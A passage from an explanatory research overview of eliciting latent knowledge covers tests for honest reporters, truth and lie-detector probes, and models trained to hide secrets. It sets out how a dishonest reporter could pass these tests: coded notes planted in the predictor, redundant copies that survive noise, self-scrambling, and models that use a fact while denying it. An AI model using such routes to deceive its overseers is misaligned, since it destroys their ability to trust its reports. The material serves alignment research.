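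This is direct evidence that answers can help a second model without being true, although it comes from one small model and a small set of training documents. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. The reward is therefore somewhat connected to truth, but the results for individual descriptions were too noisy for an owner to rely on.

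### Answers that help a person

Replacing the second AI with a person would remove the private code, since the person would read the answers as ordinary English. Developers could reward the reporter when its answers help someone forecast the rest of the video, but this favours the human simulator.

In the owner's net, a thief who takes the diamond has a 1% chance of faking the picture. If an honest reporter says that the diamond is gone, the owner therefore gives the video only a 1% chance of showing a diamond. Under the photograph plan the video shows one anyway, so the owner's squared-error penalty is 0.99², or about 0.98. If a human simulator says that the diamond is safe, the owner expects to see a diamond and the penalty is zero. The simulator's answers help the owner forecast well because they describe a world that works as the owner expects and produces the predicted video.

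The simulator needs the later video before it can answer, and predicting that video takes computation. Penalizing that computation runs into the problem of the careful thief again, because the thief's control of the camera settles what people will believe before it is clear whether the theft will happen.

### Changing the predictor's state

Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal that tests whether a reporter's answers remain consistent with each other after a change to the predictor. His *ELK Thought Dump* begins with models that reproduce the cause-and-effect relationships in what they represent. In a computer model of a hurricane, changing the air pressure in one place should have the same consequences as in the real storm. If every predictor worked like this, developers could find its representation of the hurricane by looking for computations with matching causes and effects. But a predictor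 may also reason backwards from new evidence to past events, so its computations need not follow the order of events in the world. Demski therefore proposed checking the consequences of the change after the reporter has translated them into human terms.

The reporter first answers questions about an ordinary case. People then choose a question and specify a different answer, such as "the diamond is gone" instead of "the diamond is there". The developers, or the reporter itself, look for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer. They then rerun the parts of the predictor's computation that depend on the change. The reporter answers other questions from the new state without being told that it was altered, and people judge whether the answers make sense together.

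With the direct translator, the change alters the predictor's representation of where the diamond is. After the rerun, a scale under the pedestal should show no weight, but the guard's arrival time should stay the same, because a missing diamond can't change an earlier event. People may misjudge some of these consequences, since the predictor may understand them better, but a reporter whose stories are usually implausible is probably not the direct translator.

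The test becomes harder for a human simulator if people also ask for the video to stay the same. A reporter that considers only the video will answer that the diamond is there, and people can mark this as wrong because they specified that the diamond is gone in the altered case. They know the answer however complicated the situation is, whereas every better-informed evaluator had to discover what happened in a real case, which limited the cases they could label.

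### A note left in the predictor

The first difficulty is changing one fact in the predictor's state without changing others. If a fact about the diamond always occupied the same activations, developers could alter only those. But a predictor that keeps a running list of facts has no fixed place for each one, and the reporter's answer may depend on activations scattered throughout the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center doubts that any definition of a small, targeted change works in that case.

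It then describes a reporter that exploits the test by checking one small part of the predictor's state, which the Center calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person who has watched the video. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "the diamond is gone but the video is unchanged", and simulates a person who has received that information.

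Suppose that a real change to the diamond's location alters 2,000 activations, while a coded instruction alters only 12 (both numbers are invented). A search for the smallest change will find the instruction. The reporter then gives coherent answers, because a person who knew the diamond was gone would give coherent answers too.

| Case and question | Direct translator | Simple human simulator | Simulator that reads the signal |
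|---|---|---|---|
| Altered case: is the diamond there? | "No" | "Yes" | "No" |
| Altered case: would a scale show its weight? | "No" | "Yes" | "No" |
| Real photograph plan: is the diamond there? | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |

The test rules out the simple simulator but not the simulator that reads the signal. When the planner produces a real photograph plan, nobody has written an instruction into the predictor, so the signal-reading simulator answers as an ordinary viewer would.

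*ELK Thought Dump* anticipates this counterexample, describing a reporter that leaves notes for itself in the predictor. Demski points out that such a reporter would look suspicious because it would consult the same place whatever people asked, and asks whether developers could use this to repair the test. They might penalise any reporter that behaved this way, but the notes could appear in different places or be spread across the whole state.

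Later discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, suggested ways to destroy the note, such as adding a little random noise to the altered state. But a reporter could protect a 12-activation note by storing 25 copies, which would take 300 activations, still far fewer than 2,000. Noise might also damage the translator's answers more than the simulator's, since the translator depends on the altered state. A penalty on the number of activations changed would limit the copies, but it would favour the translator only if a real change took fewer activations than a note that could survive the noise.

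In another extension, one reporter changes the predictor's state and a different one answers the questions. The second reporter would not have learned the first one's code, so it could not read the note. If the answers were poor, developers would know that at least one of the two was at fault, and could compare many pairs to find out which. This fails if separately trained reporters learn similar codes or learn to break one another's. Developers could also compress the altered state before the second reporter saw it, hoping the compressor would discard the note as irrelevant. The first reporter might then hide the note in changes that affect the forecast, which the compressor would have to keep.

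These measures make passing a message harder but not impossible, so they don't meet the worst-case standard. They could still help in practice, because a real reporter may not learn a code that survives all of them. Developers can at least alter a real model through its descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and it worked about half the time.

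### Making the predictor use a human model

Developers could also make accurate explanations useful for the predictor's own forecasts. *ELK Proposal* would require the predictor to do part of its reasoning through a fixed model of human reasoning. An encoder translates the predictor's state into human terms, the human model reasons from that translation, and a decoder converts the result back for the predictor to use in its forecast. The reporter answers people's questions from the encoder's translation. An accurate translation could let the human model work out something new, whereas if the encoder passed on only what a viewer would believe, the human model would repeat work the encoder had already done.

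Developers would randomize the time of the handover so that the encoder could not tell whether the human model was about to reason or to answer a question. Otherwise, the encoder might be honest only when the predictor needed help.

But the predictor could use the human model in other ways. The Alignment Research Center suggests that it could describe a room where a computer is running a calculation the predictor needs, and where the result will decide what happens next. The human model would then carry out the calculation, though no such computer exists. Evan Hubinger found a less strange counterexample, in which the encoder gives the human model what several imaginary cameras would record. This helps the forecast and produces the right answers in training, but it fails when a thief's trick would fool the imaginary cameras too. *ELK Proposal* gives a 90% chance that no simple design avoids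 every counterexample.

### Agreement among reporters

Some entrants proposed training many reporters, with different data or random starting points, and keeping those that agree with most of the others. Suppose eight of ten reporters are human simulators and two are direct translators. On the photograph plans, each simulator agrees with seven of the other nine reporters and each translator with only one, so this rule discards the translators. Selecting for agreement therefore makes the problem worse if training favours simulators.

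An owner who acts on any warning would do better with the same ten reporters, because two of them would report the theft. The Center thinks that including even one direct translator in the group would provide most of the value. Disagreement among the reporters is therefore a reason to reject a plan, even if only one of them objects.

### Looking for a hidden human model

A human simulator has to reason as a person would, so developers could look for that reasoning inside it. They might train a helper model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations, and reject the reporter if this was easy. The helper would have to predict something other than the labelled answers, since an honest reporter gets those right too. It could predict how people answer when they are unsure, or how confident they say they are. Developers could also measure how small a change would turn the reporter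 into a good predictor of human behaviour.

The counterexample is a scrambled human simulator, a program that gives the same answers as the ordinary one but whose internal workings are useless for any other task. Many researchers consider a strong form of such scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, plausible. It would let others run a program but learn almost nothing from its code. The reporter would need only a weaker form to pass these tests. If the translator takes 300,000 bits to describe and the simulator 100,000, scrambling could add 100,000 bits and the simulator would still be much shorter than the translator. Unscrambling it could take more work than learning to predict people from scratch, in which case the helper would gain nothing from the reporter.

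To improve on counting the predictors a reporter already works with, two entrants wanted to penalise reporters that developers could easily adapt to many predictors. A scrambled simulator also defeats this penalty, because developers can't easily adapt it to other predictors.

How much this matters depends on when developers use the test. If they use it throughout training, rewarding the reporter when the test finds no human model, the reporter may learn to hide one. If they run the test only once, after training, nothing has rewarded the reporter for scrambling itself, and the search may well find an ordinary simulator. That advantage shrinks if they keep retraining until a reporter passes.

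### What it costs to pass

These tests look for things that should accompany honest translation, such as useful answers or coherent stories, but a reporter can produce them without translating honestly. In most of the counterexamples, simulating a person is so much easier than translating that a dishonest reporter can add a code, a note or a layer of scrambling and still have the easier task. Testing for agreement fails even without these additions, because simulators already agree with one another.

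The Alignment Research Center considers some of the failures more likely than others. It assumes that random seeds, simple codes and scrambled simulators are available wherever simulation takes much less computation than translation, and it gave proposals that fail on these grounds at most honourable mentions. It accepts that a code hidden in a coherent story requires a further pessimistic assumption, that the details left open by the video can carry a message with little computation. The note in the predictor requires that the predictor have no fixed place for each fact and that the note be a smaller change than a real alteration. The outsourced thinking requires that the human model be able to do at least as much useful work on a misleading description as on an honest one.

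Those further assumptions give developers something to measure. In the example with description lengths, the simulator is 200,000 bits shorter than the translator. Passing a single test may add only a small fraction of that to the simulator's length, but passing several at once might require a code that survives paraphrasing, notes that survive noise and a way to hide its model of people. If these additions took more than 200,000 bits, a penalty on size would favour the translator. Nobody has measured either the gap or the size of these additions in a trained network, and in the Center's worst case the gap can be as large as the counterexample requires.

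## Probes that look for truth in a network's activations

A reporter can pass tests of its answers without translating honestly, so researchers have also tried to read what a network represents as true directly from its activations. If this worked reliably, developers could reward a reporter for answers that match what the predictor represents as true instead of what people believe. Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. Most experiments use language models and questions whose answers researchers can check.

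### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for each token, and the list for the last token can reflect everything that came before. A model with 8 billion parameters may have 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe multiplies each number in one such list by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.

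Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe's weights are 1.5 and −1 and its constant is −0.5. If "Paris is in France" produces the activations 2 and 1, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the probe converts to an output of 0.82. If "Paris is in Spain" produces 0 and 1, the total is −1.5 and the output is 0.18.

Researchers usually set a probe's weights using statements they have labelled true or false. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler method averages the activations for the true statements, subtracts the average for the false ones, and uses the difference as the weights. Neither method changes the language model.

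A linear probe is a very small reporter, too simple to compute what a person would conclude from a video, so it can't be a human simulator on its own. But if the network already computes what people would conclude, a probe may be able to read that as easily as the truth.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Probes trained on human labels can also learn human mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find a probe without labels. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

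It starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, one that answers "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers "No" (x⁻). The model processes both, and the researchers record the activations for the last token. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one set comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". They then adjust the probe's weights to minimise the average over all pairs of

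[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²,

where p is the probe's output. The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to one. The second penalises the probe unless at least one of its outputs is close to zero, so it can't simply answer 0.5 to everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
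| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the first row, this gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes". The loss doesn't determine whether high outputs mean true or false, so Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

The researchers tested CCS on ten sets of two-choice questions, including film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. Logistic regression with correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained much that CCS did not find. In a test closer to the purpose of ELK, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's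 accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This was early evidence that a network's activations can contain the right answer when its output is wrong. But properties other than truth are also consistent under negation. Suppose the text mentions the opinion of a character called Alice. If a probe for truth gives 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation, its loss is 0.05. If a probe for what Alice believes gives 0.95 and 0.05, its loss is 0.0025, so training selects the probe for Alice's belief.

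### Any yes-or-no feature fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem arises for any way of sorting the questions into two groups, however arbitrary. A probe that outputs 1 for x⁺ and 0 for x⁻ in one group, and the reverse in the other, has a loss of zero.

Their second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. We can turn any such probe into one that gives whatever answers we like, with the same loss, by replacing p with 1 − p on the questions whose answers we want to change. This holds for a corrected version of the loss. The confidence term in the original version favours low outputs for no good reason, so replacing outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02.

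The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying reviews as positive or negative. Many of its training runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

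In a more realistic version, each prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her randomly assigned opinion of the review. The probes predicted her opinion, not the content of the review. In another version, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave a wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her answer to the final question, but almost half the CCS probes predicted it when the text was about a company. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic.

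These results don't prove the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could predict her stated opinion by detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. Logistic regression trained on correct labels also worked well in all their experiments, so the models still represented the right answers, but the search failed to find them.

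Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS usually agreed with a method that takes the direction in which the paired activations differ most. This suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little, and that CCS mostly found whatever difference was most prominent. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), normalisation removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and CCS then relies on the unstated assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

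Collin Burns suggested that a network might contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the network's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a network predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. The vault predictor's model of its owner's beliefs would be another such set.

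### What labels leave open

Supervised probes also had problems, particularly with negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated experiments by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell on the language model LLaMA 30b. A probe trained on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects correctly classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 40.8%, worse than guessing. Training on the plain versions of these statements and 550 negated statements about companies raised this to only 52.6%.

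CCS failed in a simpler way. On pairs of plain and negated statements, one probe reached a loss of 0.009 but an accuracy of only 55.2%. Its average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect "not", a difference that normalisation was supposed to remove.

Training on more varied data can correct particular failures like these, and later probes are trained on negated statements too. Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that people can label only statements they are sure about. For those statements, "true" gives the same labels as "true and commonly believed", "easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists", so a probe for any of these properties would fit the labels.

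Checking for consistency doesn't separate truth from similar properties either. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always add up to one. Checking more rules of probability would rule out some alternatives to truth, but a careful person's beliefs can satisfy all the rules.

Even a CCS probe that found the right feature would not show how confident the model was. The CCS loss is not a proper scoring rule, so training pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 whatever probability the model assigns. For example, if the model gives a statement a probability of 0.6, outputs of 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation have a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001.

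### Models that err only for Bob

To test whether a probe follows what a model represents or what it outputs, researchers need models in which the two differ. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained existing models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. Training each of eight models on each of 12 sets of questions produced 96 quirky models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters.

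Bob's mistakes follow a rule. In the addition questions, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 32 + 45, he accepts 87 and rejects 77. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he answers according to whether it is in the eastern hemisphere.

In the most demanding test, probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then used on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This resembles the vault owner's position, since people can label only easy cases and the output on hard cases may be false. But a probe that predicts Alice's labels in training could be detecting either the truth or what the model is about to output, because the two differ only when Bob's name appears.

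Mallen and colleagues measured results with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On hard questions, a probe that learned Bob's labels from his prompts averaged 0.53, and one that learned the truth from Alice's averaged 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap. When the test changed only the name and not the difficulty, the best method closed 89% of the gap. Both percentages are shares of the AUROC gap, not of the true answers a probe recovered.

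| Probe | Uses labels | Share of the gap covered, from Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Yes | 72% |
| Difference in means | Yes | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 60% |
| CCS | Only to tell true from false | 54% |
| Main direction of difference between pairs | Only to tell true from false | 54% |

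The main advantage of unsupervised methods should be that they can also learn from questions nobody can label. But training CCS on all the questions instead of only Alice's easy ones reduced its share from 54% to 15%.

Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth under both names, while some in later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that achieved at least 95% of the best layer's margin over guessing on the training questions. For example, if the best AUROC was 0.90, they used the first layer with at least 0.88. This rule needs no labels from Bob's questions.

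The experiment is good evidence that training a model to give false answers doesn't necessarily erase its representation of the true ones. But the models had learned the facts before anyone trained them to answer as Bob, and the main experiments changed only a small part of each network. When the researchers retrained all the parameters in the models where this was feasible, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%. A well-informed person would also have answered every question correctly, so a probe for that person's beliefs would have scored as well as a probe for truth.

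### Lie detectors and role-play

By 2026, researchers were applying truth probes to much larger models, mostly to detect lies and deception. In the most thorough recent test, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*.

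When a model played a role, the researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's default belief, meaning what the model consistently answers as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, that therefore counts as a lie even though it fits the role.

When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer in that test followed a character's prompt and every true one followed the assistant's, so a probe that only detected the character would get a perfect score. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character's prompt, the AUROC of several probes fell below 0.5, so they tended to rate false answers as more honest than true ones.

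Three further tests examined what the probes had learned instead of truth. In one, earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, making the true answer less likely. In another, the model played a character who privately held a false belief but was not told to express it. In the last, the correct answer broke a formatting rule that the wrong answer followed. For example, when the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

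| What the probe learned from | Each answer's own prompt | Same character's prompt | Truth is unlikely | Character believes the falsehood | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
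| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One question, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The top row shows the researchers' own probe, and the other rows show a selection of earlier ones. Almost all the earlier probes failed the formatting test because they had learned to detect obedience rather than honesty, since honest answers in ordinary training data are also obedient ones.

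The new probe is linear too, so the improvement comes mainly from its training data. The researchers trained it on statements about city locations, Spanish words and chemical symbols. In some examples, they instructed the model to answer a question wrongly, and they included both the false answer it was told to give and the true one. The perfect scores in the last three columns were expected, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed the data to remove those confusions. The probe's score of 0.976 across 15 unrelated characters is stronger evidence, since it shows that the probe transfers from a few narrow subjects to many others. That score was at least 0.900 on all three models.

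On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all three special tests almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt. None of the three suspected confusions explains that failure, so others probably remain.

The same remedy would be hard to apply to the vault because it again requires correct labels for cases that fool a careful viewer. The definition of a lie also limits the test to facts the model states freely in its default role, and a predictor's knowledge of the photograph in front of the lens may never appear in its answers.

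A probe with a high score may also fail against a planner that searches for plans that pass the probe. If the probe catches 19 of the vault's 20 fakes, the planner will choose the one the probe misses, just as it would choose a fake that a second camera missed.

### Deception without falsehood, and the simplest rival

A probe that detects false statements can also miss deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. For example, "The camera shows a diamond on the pedestal" could be true even if the diamond were gone, and a perfect truth probe would classify it as true. The vault's owner can avoid this by requiring a "yes" or "no" answer to a direct question, but they must already know what to ask.

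*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* cites another negative result, from a more realistic test model. Wen and colleagues found simple deception probes ineffective on a model that had learned to mislead from an imperfect reward signal. Learning from such a signal is closer to how a human simulator would arise than being told to play Bob or a flat-earther.

A probe should also do better than simply asking the model. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports tests on models that its researchers had trained to lie. Asking such a model whether its own statement was true gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, asking a version of the model with extra honesty training, reached 0.88. The researchers found it hard to clearly improve on just asking. These figures aren't comparable with those for role-play, because the lies and models were different, but a paper about a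 new probe ought to report results from asking the model as a baseline.

### MechELK and its 78.3%

*MechELK*, a May 2026 preprint by Park, Choi and colleagues, makes the bolder claim that its method finds hidden knowledge in a network and makes the network express it. According to the abstract, the method identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's output is wrong or evasive.

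The method begins with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of 65,536. The method then finds features that are more active when the text contains the right answer than when it contains a wrong one, and selects the layer with the largest effect on the answer. Next, it shifts the model's activations slightly along each feature and keeps the features that make the right answer more probable. Finally, it adds these features to the model's activations and records the new answer.

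The paper's tables don't include the 78.3% figure or show how many cases it covers. They mainly show how often the altered model answers correctly. Across three models and three sets of questions, the figures in the tables average 83.1% for the altered model and 73.6% for CCS, but the text gives these averages as 84.7% and 78.5%. The text also describes a fall in false positives from 28.4% to 12.7% as a 34% reduction, when it is 55%. It credits CCS to Mallen and colleagues, who tested the method but did not invent it.

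A more serious problem than the arithmetic is that every feature-selection step Park and colleagues describe uses the correct answer. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The researchers look for features that make "Canberra" more probable, amplify them, and count a success if the model then answers "Canberra". If they had supplied "Melbourne" instead, the same steps might have produced "Melbourne". Running the method with wrong answers would show how much of the result depends on what the model knows, but none of the reported comparisons does this.

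The results are therefore evidence that the researchers can steer these models towards an answer the researchers already have, but only weak evidence that the models knew it. The vault's owner could not use the method as described, because it requires knowing where the diamond is.

### What entitles us to call it a belief

All these experiments assume that a network can represent something as true. Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs, because their training only teaches them which words tend to follow others. Murray Shanahan, for example, compares a basic language model with an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge but doesn't believe anything. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a model trained only to predict words could still have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict them, just as it helps people with goals that have nothing to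 do with truth. Researchers would then need experiments to find out whether a given model does this.

An accurate probe has not necessarily found what a network believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his advice. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. A probe could extract accurate answers from a network in the same way.

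They therefore turn to three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern in doing its task, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. The forecasts in the uncle example fail the second condition, because he buys shares according to his own opinion.

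Developers can test whether a model uses the pattern a probe has found by altering that pattern and watching what else changes. In the quirky models, the difference-in-means probe and logistic regression were about equally accurate, covering 69% and 68% of the gap. But Mallen and colleagues found that moving the activations along the difference-in-means direction changed the models' output far more than moving them along the logistic regression direction, so the models are more likely to use the difference-in-means direction.

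The condition about error matters because an honest answer can be false, for example when a thief fools the predictor. Training on the correct label for that case would penalise a probe for reading the predictor's belief accurately. Developers might then reject a good probe in favour of one that picks up some other sign of the theft.

But a pattern that represents "the viewer will think the diamond is there" can also meet all three conditions. It carries information about the viewer, the predictor may use it to forecast what the viewer does next, and it can be wrong. Meeting the conditions can show that a network represents something, but developers still need evidence about what it represents. They could check whether altering the pattern changes forecasts that depend on the diamond itself, such as the reading of a scale.

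### Facts a model stores but can't recall

When a probe finds a fact that the model's answer leaves out, the model may be unable to retrieve the fact rather than hiding it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model has stored but can't retrieve from facts it never stored.

The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can usually supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. It counts as knowing the fact if it can usually answer every one of four plain questions, two in each direction. For example, it would have to name the club where Oasis played its first gig and the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

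The researchers tested 13 models using more than 4 million responses. Models in the class of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. But the pattern of failures suggests that models do have trouble retrieving facts. They did worse when they had to answer in the reverse direction, although they could recognise the right answer from a list just as well. Rare facts were almost as likely as popular ones to be stored, but much harder to recall.

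None of this requires a motive or a reward for giving a false answer. Calderon and colleagues measured storage through the models' responses rather than probes, but they suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only from a model's activations may be of this kind, so the right prompt could bring it out.

If a probe indicates that the diamond is gone but the reporter answers that it is there, the vault's owner can try to find out why by rephrasing the question, reversing it, or giving the system time to reason. A failure of recall will often disappear after one of these changes, whereas a human simulator would give the same reassuring answer each time.

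## Models trained to describe what they or other models know

A linear probe outputs only a number, and only for the question it was trained on. The vault's owner may also want to know what is standing in front of the lens, or what the predictor forecasts the thief will do next, and developers can't train a probe in advance for every such question. Researchers have therefore trained language models to answer questions in ordinary English, either about another model's activations or about themselves. They have mostly tested these models on planted secrets, which are facts the researchers trained into a model and can use to check its answers or another model's answers about it.

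### A second model that reads the first

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about a target model's activations. They compare this to training language models to answer questions about images. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they made the data by having a commercial language model write a prompt that gives the target some attribute, such as a persona or a goal, along with a question about that attribute and the answer. The target processes the prompt, the researchers record its activations, and the model being trained learns to answer the question from them. One difficulty the survey lists is that this skill may not carry over to other cases.

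Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training and tested the results much further from it. Each of their oracles starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the number of a layer, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one recorded activation vector, v, to the oracle's own vector, h, at each placeholder:

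h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|.

This rescales v to the length of h before adding it. If h has length 10 and v has length 40, the researchers shrink v to a quarter of its size. One oracle can then take activations from several layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without separate tuning for each.

| Training task | Typical question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instruction that the target received |
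| Classification | "Is this statement true?" | Seven existing sets of labelled texts |
| Nearby text | Which words come just before or after these activations? | The text itself |

The classification task is the plan of training a reporter on human answers, applied to language models. The task about nearby text needs no labels, so any collection of documents can supply more examples. The training set has about a million examples in all. Training takes only ten processor-hours for a target with 8 billion parameters.

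### Recovering the text instead of the knowledge

An oracle can answer most of these questions by recovering the text the target was processing and answering as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion. In the vault example, an oracle that did this would be a human simulator. It would recover the forecast video from the predictor's activations and answer, as a human viewer would, that the diamond is there.

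PersonaQA tests for this with questions about facts that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, a favourite sport and four other attributes, and trained target models on 500 biographies and interviews about each person. The target then reads only "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle has to name her favourite food. In an earlier version of the test, models trained with the LatentQA method did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

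On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% after the full training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. None of these oracles had trained on activations from the altered targets, so they must have picked up some information that was absent from the text. But the targets gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when the researchers asked them an open-ended question. An oracle is therefore most useful for a model that refuses to answer or answers dishonestly.

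### Models that use a fact and deny it

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models, each of which uses a fact in its replies but denies knowing it when asked.

| Family | The secret | How the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word such as "gold" | It gives hints so that the user can guess the word |
| Side constraint | An instruction in an encoded form | It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish |
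| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | It adapts its advice to that gender |

No training example stated the Taboo and gender models' secrets, so the models had to infer them. To confirm that they had, the researchers gave each model a task that required the secret. The models scored about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompts.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus whatever a given method had extracted. Some methods used only text. Others used the secret-keeping model's internals, for example by listing the words a middle layer favoured or the features a sparse autoencoder found.

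The best methods used only text and had the model continue a passage instead of answering a question. With them, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. Almost no method revealed the Taboo word under direct questioning. Methods that used internals helped the auditor with the other two secrets, though less than the best text methods did. The same tools gave the auditor little or no help when applied to the original, unaltered models, so most of the useful signal came from the secret.

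Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results for internals by noting that a model can refuse a question without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. Internals helped more on ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to reply. This is mildly encouraging for the vault, because the predictor can't forecast the video well without using what it knows about the photograph. The owner should record activations while the predictor is forecasting, not only while a reporter answers questions.

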